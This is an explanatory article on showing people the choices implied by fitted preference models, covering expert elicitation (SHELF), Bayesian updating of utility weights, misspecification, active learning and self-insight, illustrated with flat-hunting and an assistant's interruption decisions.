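# Showing people the choices their stated preferences imply: does it help AI systems learn human values?

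## What does it mean to show people the implications of their preferences?

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how systems can work out what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings or demonstrated behaviour. A programmer could instead write the goals down in advance, but this is hard because what people care about is messy. Preference elicitation is an older practice with a wider range of uses. An analyst asks someone structured questions and uses the answers to build a model of that person's preferences. Decision analysts do this with managers, health economists with patients and market researchers with shoppers.

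In both value learning and preference elicitation, people have patience for perhaps a few dozen questions, and the resulting model then has to rank options that nobody asked about. One remedy is to show the person some of those rankings before anyone relies on them. For example, someone who has answered twenty questions about flats may find that the model built from her answers favours a flat she would never rent, and she can say so. Her objection is meant to improve the model, but whether it does is less certain than it seems.

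### The loop

The method has five steps. Suppose a person is looking for a flat and cares about the rent and the journey to work.

1. The analyst asks questions, here by offering pairs of flats and recording which one she picks.
2. The analyst fits a preference model, meaning a formula or program that scores options as that person would. In this case it might come down to a single figure: ten minutes less travel is worth £60 a month in rent.
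3. The analyst shows her some implied choices, meaning what the fitted model would choose in cases she has not yet judged. One flat costs £900 a month and is 50 minutes from work; another costs £1,100 and is 20 minutes away. Thirty minutes are worth £180 to her according to the model, and the difference in rent is £200, so the cheaper flat comes out ahead.
4. She makes a correction, meaning a statement that an implied choice is wrong. It may come with a reason: if the journey takes more than 45 minutes, she cannot reach the nursery before it closes.
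5. The analyst refits the model to take account of what she said, and the loop can start again.

The analyst learns from her reason that the model lacks a feature, the nursery's closing time. Without her explanation, the analyst might increase the model's penalty for travel until the more expensive flat ranked higher, which would also change the ranking of many other pairs.

### The practice it copies

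Statisticians who work with experts do something very similar. Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes the job as drawing out an expert's beliefs about an unknown quantity and representing them with a probability distribution. This is difficult partly because the expert gives only a few simple judgements, while the statistician needs a full distribution.

One established way of doing this is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of documents, templates and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. A trained facilitator guides the expert through it. In one common version, the expert gives a plausible range, then a median (the value the quantity is equally likely to be above or below), then two quartiles, which divide each side of the median into two equally likely parts. The software fits a standard curve to the median and quartiles.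 The facilitator can then read off figures the expert never stated, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and ask whether they look right.

Suppose an expert estimates how many patients a clinic will see next week, giving a median of 50 and quartiles of 40 and 60. On a normal curve, the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the median, so the standard deviation is 10 divided by 0.674, or about 14.8. The 5th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the median, at about 26. The facilitator tells the expert that this curve implies a one in twenty chance of fewer than 26 patients. She says 26 is far too low, because regular appointments alone nearly always bring in 35 patients. She raises her lower quartile to 43 and keeps the other two numbers.

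Her three numbers are now unevenly spaced, so no normal curve passes through them. A lognormal curve with a shifted starting point does, and it puts the 5th percentile at about 36, which she accepts. But it also raises the 95th percentile from 74 to about 82. She had said nothing about busy weeks, so the facilitator has to ask her about that figure too.

The tails of a fitted distribution depend heavily on which curve the statistician picks. The software guide for SHELF gives an example in which experts judge a candidate's share of the vote, with a median of 30% and quartiles of 25% and 40%. A beta curve fitted to these judgements has its 95th percentile at 51%, while a log Student-t curve has it at 64%. Both curves fit the three stated points closely, so someone has to ask the experts which one better matches their beliefs about the tails.

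Experts do use the chance to revise their judgements or reject the curve fitted to them. In *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (Alhussain and Oakley, 2017), an expert estimated how long he takes to translate a page of a book into Arabic. The fitted model gave a 90% interval of 12 to 23 minutes for the fifth quickest page in a hundred. He thought those times too long, changed his judgements, and then accepted the result as reasonably representing his beliefs. In *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention* (Jurek, Baltazar and colleagues, 2021), a group of experts looked at the curve fitted to their joint judgements about autism symptoms and agreed that it did not reflect their opinions. The experts in *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* (2021)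 preferred a scaled beta curve to the normal curve that fitted their provisional judgements best.

People can also accept an implication they think may be unrealistic. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes a 2014 workshop he led for the UK Department of Health, where five experts estimated how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The group rejected a Student-t curve because it didn't reflect the skew in their judgements. They settled on a lognormal curve, and O'Hagan pointed out that it gave no probability to a fall of more than 2%. The experts recognised that this was perhaps unrealistic but accepted the curve as accurate enough.

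The stated purpose of feedback is modest. Gosling, in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008), presents it as a way to help avoid misrepresenting an expert's beliefs, but adds that it cannot enable the expert to state those beliefs with absolute precision. Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, go a little further and say that feedback can improve the quality of the elicitation.

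### Does it make experts more accurate?

Protocols recommend this kind of feedback, but with little evidence to support it. Bojke, Soares and colleagues, in *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines. Fifteen discussed the importance of feedback and revision, and none advised against it, though one included a warning that it can pull experts' revised answers towards the average. For almost all the choices the guidelines covered, they found a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations.

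In the closest thing to a test in their review, epidemiologists and ecologists gave a range for an unknown quantity, said how likely the true value was to fall inside it, and could then revise the range in light of that likelihood. Their ranges grew wider, which is probably an improvement, since experts tend to make them too narrow. But these experts were reconsidering numbers they had stated themselves, not new ones supplied by a fitted curve.

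The evidence is better for feedback about outcomes. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, tend to be well calibrated. It rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. That finding does not carry over to implied percentiles, because a figure read off the expert's own curve adds no information about the world.

A direct trial would show implied percentiles to some experts and withhold them from others, then score both groups once the true values were known. Trials on that scale are rare even for comparing whole protocols. O'Hagan explains that researchers have seen them as impractical because they require many genuine experts, random allocation and true values that rarely become known. Smaller studies can show only that experts respond to this kind of feedback. In *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models* (2020), which dealt with stress symptoms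 in children with burns, three experts adjusted their curves after seeing them on screen, which removed obvious errors. The paper concludes that nobody could validate the curves against the experts' "true" beliefs. Some overconfidence also seems to have remained, since one expert spoke of having a lot of uncertainty but gave a final curve that did not reflect it.

Asking an expert to check a 5th percentile is also odd, because people judge extremes badly. SHELF relies on quartiles for this reason. O'Hagan once asked people on his courses to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow and give an upper limit for the journey time. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he had asked for a limit they were 95% confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. If people cannot produce an extreme percentile, they may not be able to recognise a wrong one. But evaluating a range may be easier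 than supplying it, and Bojke and colleagues cite research that suggests this.

The displayed number may also act as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. When O'Hagan asked course participants about the size of a religious group, those who first considered whether it exceeded 8 million gave higher average probabilities for both of his questions than those who first considered 2 million. An expert who sees 26 and objects may likewise move only partway to the figure she would have given unprompted.

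### Where the analogy weakens

A forecast can be wrong because the curve misstates what the expert believes or because the belief itself is false. Nobody can inspect the belief directly, and Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, call such beliefs "inherently unobservable". But people can check some beliefs against what happens. For example, the clinic counts its patients at the end of the week, and the translator can time himself. Cooke's classical method, another of the protocols that Soares and colleagues compare, uses this kind of check. The facilitator includes "seed" questions that only the facilitator knows the answers to, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on them.

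No outside record can show that a person is mistaken about what she wants. If the model ranks the cheaper flat first and she disagrees, the analyst can wait and see which flat she rents, but that is another choice by the same person, and she may make it in a hurry or under the influence of what the model showed her. Her satisfaction a year later is some evidence, but it comes late and concerns only the flat she took. If she formed her preference while answering the questions, as psychologists think people often do, there may be no earlier preference for the model to match.

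The scale also differs. An expert's curve describes one quantity, so checking two percentiles covers a fair share of its possible errors. A preference model with a dozen attributes implies a choice for every pair of flats in the city, and the person will look at only a handful of these pairs.

### Three kinds of feedback

People use the word "feedback" for several different displays. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), includes three of them in a single procedure. The facilitator asks whether the expert finds the four intervals between the stated figures equally likely, to check whether the expert's answers conflict. The facilitator also shows the expert the fitted curve (in the guide's example, a normal distribution with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 11%) and asks the expert to consider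 its 5th and 95th percentiles. All three have counterparts in the search for a flat.

| Kind of feedback | With an expert | With a person choosing a flat | What the person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict among one's own answers | Intervals that should be equally likely do not seem so | She picked A over B, B over C, and C over A | Which answer to change |
| Prediction for a new case | A 5th percentile of 26 | The £900 flat ranks above the £1,100 flat | Whether she would choose the same |
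| Description of the model | The fitted curve, with its mean and standard deviation | "Ten minutes less travel is worth £60 a month" | Whether the statement is true of her |

An analyst can point out conflicts between a person's answers without having a model of her preferences, and resolving every conflict will not reveal a fault in such a model. The flat-hunter's answers could be fully consistent while the model still fails to account for the nursery. A prediction can reveal that fault if the analyst happens to show her a case where it matters. A description of the model covers all cases at once, but to judge it she needs self-insight, meaning an accurate idea of what drives her own judgements. Evidence that one of these displays works is therefore weak evidence that the others do. Delphi procedures, in which experts see a summary of the whole group's answers, use another kind of display,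 which informs people about each other.

### Five measures of success

Researchers also mean different things by success. Bojke and colleagues found that, depending on the guideline, an elicitation was "valid" if it captured what the expert believed, matched reality, obeyed the laws of probability, was internally consistent or had passed peer review. For preference models, five measures are worth distinguishing.

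- Consistency is the degree to which a person's answers agree with one another, for example how rarely they run in a circle like the one in the table.
- Accuracy on held-out choices is the share of choices, kept out of the fitting, that the model predicts correctly. The person should make these choices without seeing the predictions.
- Stability on retest is how often the person answers the same questions the same way days or weeks later.
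- Endorsement is the person's own statement, after seeing the model or its implied choices, that it represents them.
- Decision quality is how well decisions made with the model turn out for the person, compared with decisions made without it. Researchers might judge this by later regret, or by whether people end up with an option that serves goals they stated beforehand.

Some of these measures limit each other. If someone with settled preferences makes a random mistake on one in ten choices between two options, she will agree with herself on only 82% of repeated questions, and a perfect model of her preferences will predict only 90% of her held-out choices. A model that predicts 88% of them would then be close to the best possible. Endorsement also needs cautious interpretation, because people may approve a model they know is flawed. The experts in O'Hagan's workshop endorsed a curve with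 a flaw that he had just pointed out to them. A person who approves a preference model may similarly mean that it is good enough, or that she wants the session to end.

Consistency is the easiest of the five to raise, and a rise means little when it comes straight after someone has shown people their inconsistencies. Consider the person who picked flat A over B, B over C, and C over A. Reversing any one of those answers makes her perfectly consistent, but her top choice depends on which one she reverses. It is B if she reverses the choice between A and B, C if she reverses the choice between B and C, and A if she reverses the choice between C and A. She could also adopt a rule such as "always take the cheapest", which will keep her choices consistent but may ignore most of what she cares about.

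Some of the improvement would have happened without any feedback. If the person who slips on one answer in ten compares three flats in pairs, her answers will form a circle about 9% of the time. If she then answers the same three questions again, without being told about the conflict, about 91% of those circles will disappear. To attribute any improvement to the feedback, a study needs to include a comparison group that answers twice without feedback, and to test both groups on new choices that were not used in the feedback.

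## How does a fitted model imply new choices, and what should a correction change?

The flat-hunter's model was a single exchange rate between travel time and rent. A model with more attributes, or features, gives each one a weight and uses the weights to score any option with measurable features. Correcting one weight therefore changes the score of every option with that feature.

### From weights to predictions

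Consider an AI assistant that has to decide whether to interrupt its user with a message or hold the message until later. It rates the urgency of the message and the disturbance an interruption would cause, each from 0 to 5. From the user's earlier answers, an analyst has fitted this utility function:

U = 2 × urgency − 1 × disturbance

U is the value of interrupting her compared with waiting, which counts as zero. A linear utility model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, so U = w · x, where x lists the features and w lists their weights.

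People do not always choose the option with the higher score, especially when two options are close. The logistic choice rule, also known as the Bradley-Terry rule, allows for this by turning the score into a probability:

P(interrupt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 1 gives 0.73 and a score of 3 gives 0.95. When someone compares two options, U is the difference between the options' scores. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds equals that difference. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used this form in *Moral Change or Noise?* to model people's views on which of two patients should receive a kidney.

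The analyst does not know the weights exactly. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, start with a normal distribution for each weight and update it after every answer with Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w)

For each possible set of weights, the analyst multiplies its earlier plausibility by the probability that a person with those weights would have given this answer. Plausibility rises for the sets of weights that made the answer likely and falls for the rest. In the example, the analyst's current belief centres on weights of 2 and −1. The two weights are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of half a point.

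### One correction, treated as an ordinary answer

A message arrives with urgency 3 and disturbance 3. The score is 6 − 3 = 3, so the model predicts "interrupt" with probability 0.95. The user sees this prediction and rejects it because it is her child's bedtime.

The simplest response is to add her refusal to the data as one more answer. With a normal prior and the logistic rule, the most probable weights after a refusal satisfy this equation:

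new weight = old weight − variance × feature value × P(interrupt)

P(interrupt) is the probability under the new weights, so the analyst has to solve for the probability and the weights together. The solution gives P(interrupt) ≈ 0.59. The weight on urgency becomes 2 − 0.25 × 3 × 0.59, or about 1.56, and the weight on disturbance falls by the same amount to about −1.44.

The result is poor. The model still favours interrupting her at bedtime, with a probability of 0.59. Its prediction for a mild case (urgency 1, disturbance 1) has also fallen from 0.73 to 0.53, although she said nothing about such cases. If she refuses again the next evening, the bedtime probability drops to 0.39 and the mild case to 0.46. The assistant then stops interrupting her at bedtime, but it also stops passing on mildly urgent messages in the middle of the afternoon.

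Whatever the weights, the score for (3, 3) is three times the score for (1, 1), so the two scores always have the same sign. No pair of weights can therefore imply refusing (3, 3) and accepting (1, 1). More answers of this kind cannot fix the problem, because the fault is in the form of the model. This is called misspecification.

### Adding the missing feature

Suppose the analyst adds a third feature that equals 1 at bedtime and 0 otherwise. The analyst knows nothing about its weight, so its prior has a mean of zero and a large variance of 25. Because the user gave bedtime as her reason, the analyst can justifiably keep the other two weights fixed and change only the new one. The new weight becomes about −4.5, and the probability of interrupting her at bedtime falls to 0.18. The mild case has a bedtime value of 0, so its probability stays at 0.73. Even if the analyst lets all three weights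 change, the new one accounts for most of the change because its variance is so large, and the probability in the mild case falls only to 0.68.

Most of the useful information here came from her reason. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) explains, and a model can account for it with any feature that correlates with the choice. Her "no" alone would be compatible with a dislike of interruptions in general, but that explanation is much less plausible once she adds "it's bedtime."

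*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a related method for robots. The robot keeps its estimates for features the user has taught well and resets those she has taught badly to a flat distribution. It also tells her which feature to concentrate on, and its choice rule then ignores the others when interpreting her answer. In simulations, the revised starting point raised performance by an average of 13% after five questions. In a study with 12 people, both the revised starting point and telling users which feature to concentrate on significantly improved what the robot learned from ten questions per task. However, the researchers told participants what to aim for, so the study tested how well people convey known goals, not how they discover their own.

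The new weight also implies choices the user has never stated. At bedtime, with a disturbance of 3, the model now favours interrupting her once urgency exceeds about 3.75. She might agree, or she might want to be interrupted only for an emergency as serious as a fire. This matters because answers that concentrate on one feature carry no information about how to balance it against the others. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, when only one feature needed attention, performance peaked after a few such questions and then declined. The analyst should therefore use an urgent message at bedtime as the next implied choice.

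"Bedtime" may also be the wrong description. She may object to interruptions whenever she is with her child, or at any time after seven. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) warns that a single correction provides very little information, because so many features could be missing. One remedy is to collect examples in which the new feature gradually fades. In a robotics method described in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person who wants the robot to keep away from a laptop guides it from above the laptop to a position further away. For the assistant, the analyst could ask about moments from bath time until an hour after the child has fallen asleep.

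### Four readings of a correction

People often correct a choice without giving a reason, so the analyst has to work out what kind of correction it is. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation that point to several possible explanations. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules that a simple weighted sum would miss. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements, which some said might change with more information about the patients.

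The table gives four interpretations of the user's refusal and shows how each one changes the model. Before the correction, the probabilities were 0.95 at bedtime and 0.73 in the mild case.

| Reading | Change to the model | P(interrupt) at bedtime | P(interrupt) in the mild case | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy answer | Shift the existing weights | 0.59 | 0.53 | "Here is that case again. What would you choose?" (asked some days later) |
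| Hard constraint | Exclude all weights that favour interrupting | 0.50 at most | 0.50 at most | "Are you certain, or was it a close call?" |
| Missing feature | Add bedtime and leave the other weights alone | 0.18 | 0.73 | "What if the same message came at three in the afternoon?" |
| Changed mind | Give older answers a quarter of their former weight | 0.23 | 0.40 | "Do you still agree with these earlier answers?" |

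A refusal may be a **noisy answer**, since people contradict themselves fairly often. In the kidney study that used repeated choices, Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who had answered the same questions in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when a scenario involved many trade-offs. A slip is therefore most likely when the score is close to zero. At a score of 3, the model gives a refusal a probability of only about one in twenty.

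The analyst can also ask how confident the person is in each answer. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which fits vibration patterns to people's tastes, uses their stated confidence to set how much noise the model assumes in each answer. In the logistic rule, this means multiplying U by β, which is small for an unreliable answer. If β is 0.25 for the user's refusal, the bedtime probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.91.

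A system can also estimate β from the correction itself. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this for robots. If no set of weights makes a correction likely, β is low for all of them, and the robot learns little from the correction. This would protect the mild case in the example, but the assistant would keep interrupting bedtimes until somebody supplied the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when its model is flexible enough to explain almost anything.

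**Hard constraint.** Here the analyst treats the refusal as certainly right and discards every pair of weights that gives (3, 3) a positive score. The remaining pair closest to the old weights is 1.5 and −1.5. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) uses answers in this way to shrink the set of possible weights, and proves how fast the set shrinks if people make no errors. If someone does make an error, the true weights may be permanently discarded. Before the refusal, the analyst's distribution gave a probability of only 8% to weights that satisfy this constraint, which is a reason to doubt either the constraint or the model. The analyst cannot write "never at bedtime" as a constraint until the model includes bedtime.

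The user may have changed her mind. Perhaps she has started a demanding job and now wants fewer interruptions of every kind, in which case she wants the mild case to fall from 0.73 to 0.40. *ODIN* (2025), a paper on database queries, mentions two standard ways to handle drifting preferences. A system can use only recent feedback, or it can gradually reduce the influence of older feedback. Either would be a mistake if the problem was bedtime, because the analyst would discard or discount sound answers about the rest of the day. A real change is also hard to recognise from choices alone. Some repeat participants in the kidney study seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others varied without any clear pattern.

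The most direct test for a missing feature is to change that feature and keep everything else the same. If the user would accept the same message at three in the afternoon, with the same disturbance, the time of day matters. If she also refuses that message, the analyst can show her some of her earlier answers and ask whether she still agrees with them. If she does, the analyst needs a different explanation for her two refusals, perhaps another missing feature.

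Earlier answers may not reveal that the model is missing a feature, even if that feature was present when the person answered. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu describe someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop, at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. Her movements fit both explanations equally, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), Blair, Larson and Law similarly use a language model to guess which features explain a person's judgements, suggest others, and ask whether the guess is right. The assistant could likewise ask, "Is it because of bedtime, or would you say the same about any evening?"

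### Choosing which cases to show

A follow-up question comes after a correction, but the analyst first has to show a case that provokes one. Active learning means choosing the next question so that its answer is expected to be as informative as possible. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, measure this as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

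H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first term is the model's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain she herself would be, averaged over the weights she might have.

In the example, a message with an urgency of 2 and a disturbance of 4 has a score of zero, and asking about it has an expected information gain of about 0.37 bits, compared with 0.20 bits for the original (3, 3) case. A message with an urgency of 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.2 also scores zero, but asking about it would yield almost no information, because her answer would be nearly random whatever her weights. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a question that splits the possible speeds in half but that no one can answer.

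Active learning of this kind searches for the best weights while assuming that the list of features is correct. Showing people the model's confident predictions tests the model itself. If a predicted probability of 0.95 is right, the answer has an entropy of only −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. The analyst should therefore expect to learn little from the answer, but a rejection would be strong evidence against the model.

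Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the model lacks a feature that matters in this case, and that the user would then be equally likely to say yes or no. If she rejects a prediction of 0.95, the chance of a missing feature rises to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.53.

If she accepts it, the chance falls to about 5.5%. If the prediction had been 0.5, neither answer would have changed the analyst's suspicion.

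The calculation depends on the stated confidence being accurate, but 0.95 comes from the most probable weights and ignores the uncertainty around them. Averaging over that uncertainty gives a probability of about 0.86, and a rejection then raises the chance of a missing feature to just under 30%. An analyst who uses 0.95 will mistake poorly estimated weights for missing features.

Machine learning researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns". In an example from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), a classifier labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Active learning will not find such errors, since the classifier is not uncertain about them. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) adds that a few confident errors are expected, so the search should target places where errors are more frequent than the classifier's confidence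 implies.

Misspecification can also remove the advantage of active learning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with known preferences, asked each up to 50 questions, and tested the fitted models on 1,000 held-out choices. When the simulated people relied on features that the model lacked, accuracy fell and active learning's lead over random questions shrank. In simulations with ten features, when people switched to entirely new preferences partway through, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. With ordinary noise in the answers, however, one of the two active methods kept its lead.

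The reason is that active learning produces an unusual collection of cases. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) illustrates that this does no harm if the form of the model is right, but makes predictions worse elsewhere if the form is wrong. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits a model's error into three parts. The first comes from the form of the model, and no choice of cases can reduce it. The second comes from having limited data, and the third depends on whether the first two reinforce or offset each other. Their method therefore looks for cases that are informative, resemble those the model will be used on, and help the errors offset each other. In their experiments, it did better than choosing cases for information alone.

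For the assistant, this means drawing some cases at random from the user's ordinary week, regardless of the model's confidence. The analyst should also add edge cases, where the features take extreme values or combine in ways the user's answers never covered. For example, the original model gives a probability of 0.99 to interrupting her when urgency and disturbance are both 5, but that figure may only result from extrapolating a linear trend too far.

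High-stakes cases are worth showing to people even when the model is confident. Suppose wrongly holding back a delivery notice does 1 unit of harm and wrongly holding back a carbon monoxide alert does 100. A 5% chance of error on the alert then has an expected harm of 5, while a 40% chance of error on the notice has an expected harm of 0.4.

### How many to show, and when to stop

The number of random cases needed depends on how common an error the analyst wants to catch. If the model is wrong about a proportion q of the cases it will meet, the chance that n random cases include at least one error is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At an error rate of 10%, ten cases have a 65% chance of including an error, and twenty have an 88% chance. If the user looks at twenty cases and rightly approves them all, the analyst can rule out an error rate above about 14% with 95% confidence. This is fairly weak assurance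 for twenty questions, and it applies only to the random cases, because edge cases are a poor guide to how often errors occur in normal use.

Several rules exist for deciding when to stop asking:

- Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information each question is expected to yield, such as the time it takes to answer. The robot stops when even the best remaining question costs more than it is worth.
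- Minimax regret considers the most that a recommendation could lose compared with the best option, over all the weights that the answers still allow. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), answers act as constraints on those weights. With the rule in *RIGA* (2023), questions end once the worst possible loss falls below a chosen tolerance.
- The system built by Blair and colleagues asks about the case where it is least confident, and is designed to repeat this until its confidence in every remaining case passes a threshold.

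A system that uses minimax regret can stop asking questions early because it only has to find a good decision, and many different weights may lead to the same one. However, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that small regret over one set of options does not show that the weights are accurate, or that regret will be small over another set. For example, an assistant that has learned enough to handle email may not have learned enough to handle phone calls.

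These rules all rely on the model's own uncertainty estimates, so the assistant could satisfy every one even if its model had no feature for bedtime. A sensible analyst would therefore also require the model to pass a test on new, randomly chosen cases. If the model makes twenty predictions, each with a well-calibrated probability of 0.95, the person will reject about one on average. Four or more rejections would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and would be a reason to look for a missing feature before asking anything else.

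### Why a reply to a prediction is not an independent answer

The user saw the prediction before she replied, and it may have influenced her. The calculations so far don't account for that influence. The prediction also came from her earlier answers. If she approves it because it looks reasonable, and the analyst counts her approval as new evidence, the earlier answers count twice.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, worked out a correction for replies given as probabilities. They assume that a person combines what she sees with what she already knows, in the way Bayes' rule prescribes. Her own knowledge is then whatever remains after dividing out the displayed figure:

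her own evidence = odds in her reply / odds displayed

Suppose the display gives a 95% chance that some feature matters, or odds of 19 to 1, and she replies "95%". The ratio of her odds to the displayed odds is 1, so her reply adds no new evidence. An analyst who treated her reply as independent would multiply 19 by 19, get odds of 361 to 1, and become 99.7% sure.

In a test of the method, people judged whether 70 keywords would help predict the star ratings in reviews of kitchen products. After exclusions, 23 people started with sliders set to zero, and 22 started with sliders set to the machine's estimates. Without any human input, the model's mean squared error was 1.835. Replies from the first group reduced it to 1.749, and replies from the second reduced it to 1.744 when used without correction. Dividing out the displayed estimates required no extra questions and gave a modest further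 gain, lowering the second group's error to 1.705 and improving predictions for all 22 people.

The method assumes that people weigh the displayed figure correctly. If someone ignores the figure, dividing it out removes knowledge that was their own. If they give it too much weight, some of the double counting remains. Ten of the 22 people said they had not considered the machine's estimates much.

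For simple yes-or-no replies, the analyst could use a likelihood with one extra number, a, the chance that the person approves whatever she sees:

P(approve) = a + (1 − a) × P(she would choose it unprompted)

The probability of a rejection is then (1 − a) times what it would otherwise be, whether or not the model lacks a feature. That factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so a rejection is as strong evidence as before, but an approval is weaker evidence. With a at 0.3, approval of the 0.95 prediction lowers the probability of a missing feature from 10% to about 7%, whereas an unprompted choice would have lowered it to 5.5%. This version assumes that people never reject a prediction merely to be contrary. The analyst could estimate a by occasionally showing a prediction that did not come from the person's model and recording how often she approves it.

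It is simpler to ask the user for her choice first and show her the prediction afterwards. Her first answer is then an ordinary observation, and any change she makes after seeing the prediction can be recorded separately. This is practical in an interview but not in daily use, where the assistant acts and the user objects only when she feels strongly enough. Her silence is weak evidence of approval, since she may have been too busy to complain. When she does step in, her alternative need not be ideal. If she moves a notification to nine o'clock, she has shown that she prefers nine to now, but ten might suit her better. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) interprets corrections to robots as comparisons like this one, and finds that the timing of an intervention is informative as well as the change people make.

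## Can people recognise an accurate model of their own preferences?

So far, the assistant's user has recognised wrong predictions. She refused the bedtime interruption, and the analyst only had to work out why. Real people may be less reliable. The loop can help them only if their first answers need correcting and they can tell a model that fits them from one that doesn't. There is good evidence of a gap between what people say matters to them and what drives their choices, but the evidence that they can recognise a wrong model is much weaker.

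### Preferences formed on the spot

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often have no ready answer when asked what they want, so they work one out while answering. This constructed preference can depend on the task. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that people evaluate attributes in general when they answer a survey, but evaluate the particular thing in front of them when they do a rating task.

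Suppose the flat-hunter rates the importance of natural light at 80 out of 100, though she has never lived in a dark flat or had to pay extra for a bright one. The model ranks a sunny flat above a darker one that costs £150 a month less, and she rejects the ranking. Her 80 was an honest answer about how much light matters to her in general, but now she is deciding whether it is worth an extra £150 a month.

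This leaves the analyst plenty to correct, but what a correction means depends on whether the person already had a settled preference. If she did, her rejection shows that the analyst measured it badly. If she is forming the preference as she compares the two flats, her rejection is partly a decision, and an accurate model is one that predicts what she will decide in similar cases.

### Reported and fitted weights

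Judgment analysis is a branch of psychology that measures what drives people's judgments without relying on their own account. In its main technique, policy capturing, a researcher asks someone to judge many cases that differ in known ways, then uses regression to estimate how much weight the person gave each piece of information. These weights are the person's "policy", which is much the same thing as a preference model. The researcher can then ask the person how much each piece of information mattered and measure self-insight by comparing the stated weights with the estimated ones.

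The theory behind this is the lens model. Egon Brunswik devised it to explain perception, and Kenneth Hammond and others extended it to judgment in general. People often can't observe what they are judging, so they infer it from cues. A doctor can't see pneumonia directly, for example, but can listen to a cough and take a temperature. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on British general practitioners (GPs), sets out the equation that relates judgments to the truth:

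r = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Rs measures how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judgments, and Re measures how well another weighted sum reproduces the truth. G is the correlation between the two sums, and C is the correlation between the parts of the judgments and the truth that the sums leave unexplained.

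Preferences have no outside truth to put into the equation, but a researcher can use scores calculated from the person's stated weights instead. Those scores are themselves a weighted sum, so Re is 1, the second term disappears, and r = G × Rs. Suppose the flat-hunter's stated weights predict her ratings of flats with a correlation of 0.6, and even the best-fitting weights achieve only 0.8, because she is inconsistent or follows rules that a weighted sum can't express. Perfect self-insight would then have given a correlation of only 0.8, so the 0.6 understates her self-insight. Her G is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

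In one of Harries's studies, 33 GPs judged how likely they would be to prescribe lipid-lowering drugs to hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues such as age, smoking and family history. The GPs then rated how much each cue had influenced them. On average, their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the weights fitted to their judgements. Across the tasks in the thesis, Harries found that only about four of the 12 or 13 cues influenced the average doctor, and that doctors tended to over-rate some cues. Their stated policies also resembled one another more than their fitted policies did.

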